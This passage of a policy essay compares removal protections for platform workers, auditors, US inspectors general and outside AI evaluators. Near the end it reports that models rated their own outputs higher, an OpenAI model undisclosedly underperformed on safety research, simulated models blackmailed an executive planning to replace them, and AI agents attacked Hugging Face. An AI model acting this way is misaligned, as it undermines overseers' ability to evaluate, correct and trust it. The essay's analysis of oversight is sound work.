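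Most workers cannot yet use these rights. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but 23 of the 27 missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late governments to court, but a directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a courier in Berlin cannot yet sue a platform for breaking it, though the GDPR still applies.

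### Deactivation in Seattle and Australia

Seattle regulates the reasons for a deactivation as well as the procedure. Its ordinance, in force since January 2025, covers delivery and similar app-based work but not rideshare driving. A company's deactivation policy must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations, and it may not remove someone solely because of average customer ratings. The City of Seattle's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance SMC 8.40 Notice of Rights* states that workers must get 14 days' notice, with the reasons and every record the company relied on, except in cases such as egregious misconduct. A courier in Seattle can therefore see and answer the evidence before losing work, which SB 947 does not guarantee to employees in California.

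Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* explains that until June 2027 the city can check only whether a company followed the procedure, not whether it had a permissible reason. Workers can challenge the reason themselves, first through the company and then in court. By March 2026, 249 workers had asked the office about the law. The office had helped more than 30 regain their accounts and had made companies repeat the process in more than 20 cases. These figures don't measure how many wrongful deactivations the city missed.

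Uber and Instacart argued that Seattle's ordinance violated the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the ordinance in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). Two of the three judges held that it regulates the closing of accounts, which is conduct, and affects speech only incidentally. Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, thought that requiring a written policy did compel speech. The companies asked the court to reconsider, and Seattle opposed the request in June.

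Platform workers in Australia can challenge an unfair deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. The most important ruling so far concerns Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats driver in Canberra who had made more than 5,800 deliveries. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that Uber removed him for falling below an 85% satisfaction rate. Uber did not tell him about that target until February 2025, but it counted some ratings from before then. Only 7.2% of deliveries received a rating. Of his last 100 ratings before the preliminary notice, 20 were negative, and nine of those had no explanation.

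Software ran the process up to and including that notice. A human team then considered Ayyub's reply, but could take into account only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanations about parking, traffic and apartment buildings. In April 2026 a three-member bench ordered Uber to restore his account and found that he should receive lost pay. It held that the official code on deactivation requires a person to weigh the relevant considerations. The reviewers could read Ayyub's explanations but not act on them, so they did not provide the judgment the code requires.

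Part of the rating method was also statistically weak. Uber separately required 85% satisfaction over a driver's last ten rated trips, which means at least nine positive ratings. If ratings are independent, a driver who pleases 90% of customers would fail that test about 26% of the time by chance. A person who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect this, and Uber had not disclosed the method to drivers.

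Workers have won other cases. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission ordered reactivation and compensation for lost pay even though Uber had already let the driver back. It made similar orders against Amazon in *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025). But Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) summarises the failed claim of an Uber driver with 16,000 trips, whom the company had removed over reports of substance abuse. Two applicants before Ayyub had also failed to persuade the Commission that the 85% target was unreasonable. They represented themselves, whereas Ayyub had a lawyer and union support, so a right to contest a score may be of little use without expert help.

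| | EU directive | Seattle | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice or reasons | Written reasons by the effective date | Usually 14 days' notice, with reasons and records | Warning and a chance to respond under the code |
| Limits on the grounds | Left mainly to other law | No removal for average ratings alone | Tribunal can judge whether the standard was reasonable |
| Outside review | Courts or other dispute bodies | Private lawsuit | Fair Work Commission |
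| Typical remedy | Correction or compensation | Repeated process or restored account | Restored account and lost pay |

### Whether contractors should have weaker protection

The best argument for weaker rules is that customers should be free to change suppliers. A hospital that finds a better cleaning company should not have to prove that the old one did something wrong, and a cleaning company with twenty clients can survive losing one. Employment law is designed for a more dependent relationship. This argument supports a broad power to end a contract, but it does not justify falsely accusing a supplier of dishonesty, because a customer can leave without making any accusation.

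Notice also gives a dishonest courier more time to commit fraud, and detailed reasons may reveal how the company detects it. Uber says that Seattle's law has kept problematic couriers on its platform longer and affected thousands of orders, according to Legal Newsline. But the law allows immediate removal for egregious misconduct, which includes intentionally causing economic harm. The debarment rules also let officials suspend a contractor first and hear its case afterwards. When a removal is urgent, it is therefore better to delay the hearing than to refuse one.

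The effect of scale is harder to judge. If a platform closed 10,000 accounts a month and spent half an hour reviewing each, it would need about 33 reviewers working 150 hours a month. A global company could afford them far more easily than a small one. Seattle exempts companies with fewer than 250 app-based workers worldwide, according to Mondaq. Scale raises the cost of checking, but it also makes some checking more valuable, because a company that automates to handle so many workers can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts.

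Dependence on a client is a better reason for protection than the word "employee" in a contract. Old Dominion was a company, but losing the military's trust threatened its business much as dismissal threatens an employee's livelihood. Australia extends similar protection to some truckers who own their vehicles, according to an article in Owner Driver. A law could give stronger rights to anyone who earns most of their income from one client, but a platform cannot see what a courier earns elsewhere, and some workers would not want to reveal it.

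Australia instead uses length of service, which a company can check from its own records. To qualify, a platform worker must have worked through the app for at least six months. This test is simple to apply but imprecise, because it ignores how much the worker depends on the work. Fair Work Mate describes an Uber driver who started on 8 November 2025 and lost his account on 3 May 2026. The Commission dismissed his case because he was a few days short of six months.

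## Auditors, inspectors general and outside evaluators

In May 2020 President Trump removed Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general, whose job was to investigate waste and misconduct in the department. Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, had recommended the removal. Linick's office was investigating whether Pompeo had used government staff for personal errands, and how he had used an emergency declaration to approve arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Pompeo denied retaliating and said he had not known about the errands inquiry, although he had answered written questions for the arms sales inquiry. Trump said he did not know Linick and had acted because the State Department asked him to. Linick's office later found that the emergency declaration was lawful, but that Pompeo and his wife had broken ethics rules by making more than 100 personal requests of staff.

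There are two reasons to treat the removal of an overseer differently from other removals. First, the people under scrutiny often propose it, as Pompeo did. Second, an overseer works for people who cannot check matters themselves. A worker wrongly dismissed from a shop bears most of the loss, and money can repair some of it. But when a company wrongly dismisses an honest auditor, its investors may rely on false accounts, and compensating the auditor does not help them.

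Despite these reasons, it should be possible to remove an overseer. Some auditors are careless, and the people they audit may be the first to notice. A good rule has to allow those people's complaints to be considered without letting them choose their own overseer.

### How the law protects company auditors

A company's directors prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them. The directors deal with the auditor all year and are usually the ones who propose replacing the auditor.

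In Britain, directors cannot remove an auditor alone. Under section 510 of the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders may remove an auditor before the end of the term by a majority vote at a meeting. Section 511 requires special notice of at least 28 days for the resolution, and the company must immediately send the auditor a copy. The auditor may then write a reply of reasonable length, which the company must normally send to shareholders. If the reply arrives too late or the company fails to send it, the auditor can have it read out at the meeting. A court can block the reply if the auditor is using it to spread defamatory claims.

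These provisions give the auditor a chance to respond, which Gonzales did not have before the draft appeal board. The Act also limits the grounds for removal by treating dismissal over a disagreement about accounting or audit methods as unfair to shareholders, who can ask a court for a remedy. The auditor cannot bring that claim, so the protection is weak in a family company where the directors who want the auditor removed own all the shares and control the vote.

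European Union law allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on "proper grounds," which exclude disagreements about accounting treatment or audit procedure. When a listed company, bank or insurer chooses a replacement, the law also requires its audit committee, a group of mostly independent directors, to follow a set process. The committee must normally recommend at least two candidates, give reasons for its preference, and state that no third party influenced the recommendation. It might find that hard to state if an AI vendor that ranked the candidates also did business with one of them.

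The United States relies more on disclosure. The audit committee of a listed company hires and oversees the auditor, and can dismiss it without proving good cause, but the company must announce the change to investors within four business days. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, says this deadline has no exceptions, even if the annual report is due within days. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the main set of disclosure rules, specifies what the announcement must contain. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether the audit committee or board recommended or approved the decision. It must also disclose any adverse or qualified opinion from the last two financial years, and certain disagreements with the auditor. Guidance from the SEC, the US securities regulator, extends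 the period for disagreements to the date the auditor left, so a company cannot hide a dispute by dismissing the auditor early in a new financial year.

The company must also show the announcement to the former auditor, ask for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with it, and publish that letter. These letters are often a single sentence of agreement, but an auditor who objects can contradict the company in public. An auditor's statement can have a large effect. When Ernst & Young resigned from the server maker Super Micro in October 2024, it said it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, and the shares fell by about a third in a day. A special committee of the board later found no evidence of misconduct and disputed Ernst & Young's conclusions. Disclosure let investors compare the two accounts, though it did not settle which was right.

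These systems all let managers recommend a removal, but require them to persuade someone else or explain themselves in public. AI's role in the recommendation can still go undisclosed. Item 304 requires a company to disclose whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change, but not who first suggested it. A British company must circulate the auditor's reply, but the Act doesn't require it to disclose that its finance software proposed the removal. An auditor who doesn't know this cannot point out that the same software produced the disputed figures.

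### The 2025 removals of inspectors general

The president may remove most US inspectors general for any reason, but since 2008 the law has required written reasons to both houses of Congress at least 30 days in advance. In his letter about Linick, Trump wrote only that he no longer had the fullest confidence in him. The administration put Linick on leave at once, so the notice period did not protect him or his investigations. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", and by restricting the use of leave during the notice period.

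On 24 January 2025 the White House removed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately. The emails cited "changing priorities", and Congress had not received the notice or reasons the law requires. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington held that the removals broke the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that the president could send Congress the required explanation and lawfully remove them again 30 days later.

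The removals were therefore unlawful, but they still took effect. A month's delay would not have saved the inspectors' jobs, so Reyes's reasoning is sensible if the 30-day notice exists to protect those jobs. It is less convincing if the notice exists to protect Congress, because an order restoring the inspectors for a month would have given legislators time to ask what each inspector was investigating and who wanted the investigation to stop. Under *Stone*, by contrast, the employee stays on the payroll even if a proper process would probably also end in removal.

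In a related constitutional case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without any of the causes that the statute requires. His lawyers argued to the Supreme Court that Congress could not limit his removal power to those causes, and that courts cannot return a dismissed official to office. The first argument does not automatically defeat the notice rule for inspectors general, because a president who must write to Congress can still remove any of them. The second would matter more to inspectors general, because if courts could never reinstate an official, an inspector removed without notice could at most receive back pay.

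The constitutional objection is also why Congress chose notice over stricter protection. The objection does not apply to company auditors or to evaluators inside private AI companies, so legislators could protect them by requiring proper grounds for removal, as the EU does for auditors.

AI may weaken the duty to give case-specific reasons. In 2022, writing a detailed justification for each of 17 removals would have taken officials some work, and while doing it they might have noticed that an inspector had done nothing wrong. A language model can now write all 17 in minutes from public reports. The letters to Congress would be detailed and specific, but would not show that anyone had considered the cases. Legislators would have to ask for the evidence behind the reasons and who requested each removal.

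### Judging one's own cause

English judges have long held that nobody may judge their own case. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside rulings that Lord Chancellor Cottenham had made in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. Nobody thought the shares had influenced him, but owning them was enough to disqualify him, so his opponent did not have to prove anything about his state of mind.

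That makes the rule attractive for AI systems, because their motives are hard to establish. But it applies in its strict form only to the person who decides. When an adviser has the interest, courts look at how much the adviser contributed to the decision, as in *Hot Holdings* and *Baker*.

Suppose an AI company uses its own model to watch for data leaks. The model detects that an outside evaluator has downloaded an unusual number of training transcripts and recommends suspending the evaluator's account. The evaluator is studying that same model and is there to read transcripts. A security manager who checks the download log will find it accurate and may approve the suspension without anyone asking whether the model should make recommendations about its own evaluator.

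The company has the most obvious conflict of interest in this example. It trained the model, it profits if the evaluation goes well, and it wrote the instructions that define a suspicious download. A court would not need a theory of the model's motives, because it could treat the recommendation as the company's own, as Judge McMahon did with ChatGPT's answers in the humanities grants case.

Models can also introduce a bias that nobody at the company intended. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and people, even where human judges thought the quality equal. When the researchers trained the models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew. Lianmin Zheng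 and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought they had too little data for a firm conclusion.

Companies have long since replaced all these models, and the cause may be ordinary. Other researchers have found that models give higher ratings to text they can easily predict, whether or not they wrote it. That bias could still harm an overseer. Suppose a company drafts its internal risk report with its own model, then asks the model to compare that report with a critical one by outside evaluators. The model may rate the internal report as clearer and better argued because it reads like the model's own work, and managers could cite the comparison as evidence that the evaluators are not very good. A company can check for this by having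 people or another model rewrite both reports in the same style and seeing whether the ratings change.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had sometimes done worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Neither this finding nor the research on self-preference shows an AI system recommending an overseer's removal out of self-interest. A model that prefers its own summary of a news article is doing something very different from trying to get rid of a critic, and the poor research work OpenAI reported did not involve a recommendation about anyone.

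In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers, placed in a simulated company, sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The experiments are a reason to test whether a model treats people differently if they have power over it. A developer could give a model two copies of the same access log, one naming an evaluator who is studying that model and the other naming someone who is studying a different system, and compare its recommendations.

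### Who can end an outside evaluator's access

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. There are no agreed standards or legislation for these reviews, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, so the evaluators' position depends on contracts and public promises.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The company says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees may not see customer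 data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's other outside evaluators have fewer rights than METR. The company is setting up three levels of access, and only METR is at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval.

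Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their daily work is similar, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, because their power comes from legislation. Anthropic selected METR, supplies the laptops and controls the accounts, so it can end the access unless its contract with METR prevents that. METR's main protection is publicity. It could announce that it had lost access, which would embarrass Anthropic after its promise of openness, but it could no longer see what was happening inside the company.

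OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and it kept more control. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says the lab's access is not comparable to that. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The published terms don't explain how either side could end the pilot early.

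Transluce has some protection against unreasonable restrictions. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though the company covers its computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee if the usual route is insufficient. The committee also receives the unredacted report. Like an audit committee, it stands between the overseer and the managers under review, although it belongs to the same organisation as the managers.

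Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. This is a good rule, much like the ban on dismissing auditors over accounting disagreements, but it is harder to enforce because the evaluator cannot see what OpenAI has withheld and so cannot easily tell the real reason.

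The company can also limit whom evaluators talk to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

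Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's terms, under which it cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed all thought the new arrangements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They had been dismissed ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration, and had worked closely on METR's report about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Whether or not these dismissals were justified, a company that can dismiss employees for talking to evaluators can cut off an evaluator's information without changing the evaluator's contract.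 Protections for outside overseers therefore have to cover the insiders who help them.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of reducing the whole assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff. He said Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. A public log of requests and answers, like the one Transluce plans to publish, would settle much of the argument.

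Some of these limits have reasonable grounds. Evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor, so the companies discussed having employees observe them and preventing anyone from working inside two laboratories at once. But the second measure would make evaluators more dependent on a single company, which Anthropic says they should avoid.

The short terms of the OpenAI agreements may matter more than any power to end them early. A company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can wait for the agreement to expire, after six weeks or four months, and choose someone else. The law on company auditors covers this tactic. British law also requires special notice of a resolution to replace an auditor whose term is ending, and gives that auditor a right to reply. In the United States, Item 304 applies to auditors who decline to stand for re-election as well as those the company dismisses. The published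 descriptions of the OpenAI pilots include no comparable duty to explain a decision not to renew.

| Overseer | Who can end the role | Limit on the grounds | Who learns why |
|---|---|---|---|
| British company auditor | Shareholders, by majority vote | Shareholders can go to court over improper grounds | Shareholders, who also receive the auditor's reply |
| Auditor of a US listed company | Audit committee | None in general | Investors, who also see the auditor's letter |
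| US inspector general | President | None, but Congress must get reasons | Both houses of Congress, 30 days ahead |
| Evaluator inside an AI company | In practice, the company | Whatever the contract provides | Whoever reads the evaluator's report |

### A bar, or disclosure and independent review

One response to the conflict of interest is to prohibit companies from using an AI system, or any other model from the same developer, to recommend removing or restricting someone who is evaluating that system. Supporters can argue that companies would lose little under this rule, because a person could raise the same concern. The rule would also remove the need to prove afterward that a model's recommendation was self-serving, which is nearly impossible.

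Disclosure alone may be a poor substitute. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in a 2005 experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI system may not exaggerate in response to a disclosure rule. But managers could still discount its advice too little, as the estimators did, since participants in the résumé experiment were swayed even by advice they thought was poor.

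The best argument against a ban on AI recommendations is that software can detect when an auditor is failing. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts probably did not exist. Ernst & Young had audited the company for about a decade. For several years it relied on documents from a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank that supposedly held much of the money. A program that checked audit files for missing confirmations could have found this quickly, and a ban on such findings would have protected the auditor at the investors' expense.

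But the proposed bar would not have covered that program unless the auditor was also evaluating it. The argument is much stronger against a general ban on AI recommendations about overseers than against a ban that applies only to the system under review.

Even a narrow bar would be easy to evade. A manager could ask the model to "summarise concerns" about an evaluator, or steer the summary with a leading question like the one at Andon Market, and then write the recommendation personally. To work, the bar would have to cover any assessment of the evaluator's conduct, not just documents labelled recommendations. The company would also need to keep the prompts.

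It would be unwise, though, to exclude an AI system's factual reports. If an evaluator is copying model weights to a private server, the company needs to know within minutes, and its own software may be the only thing monitoring the transfer. A sensible rule would let the system report the transfer with the log attached, and let a human suspend the account for a few days. Someone outside the team under evaluation would then hear the evaluator's response and decide whether to end the access. US debarment rules also allow suspension before a hearing and decision in urgent cases.

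Independent review is difficult because few capable AI systems are independent of the companies under evaluation. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If neither company's models may assess METR, a reviewer who wants AI help must use another developer's model, and that developer may face METR's scrutiny next year or may want to see a rival embarrassed. The final judgment therefore has to come from people who do not answer to any developer, and they would have to check the logs themselves.

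A bar on recommending removal also doesn't prevent an AI system from helping to keep a poor evaluator. A company may prefer an evaluator who misses problems, and its AI system may praise that evaluator's work. Wirecard's managers, for example, had good reason to keep an auditor who did not check with the bank. British law partly deals with this conflict for listed companies, banks and insurers. The regulator, or shareholders with at least 5% of the votes, can ask a court to remove an auditor on proper grounds even if the directors are content. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a similar right to demand a better evaluator.
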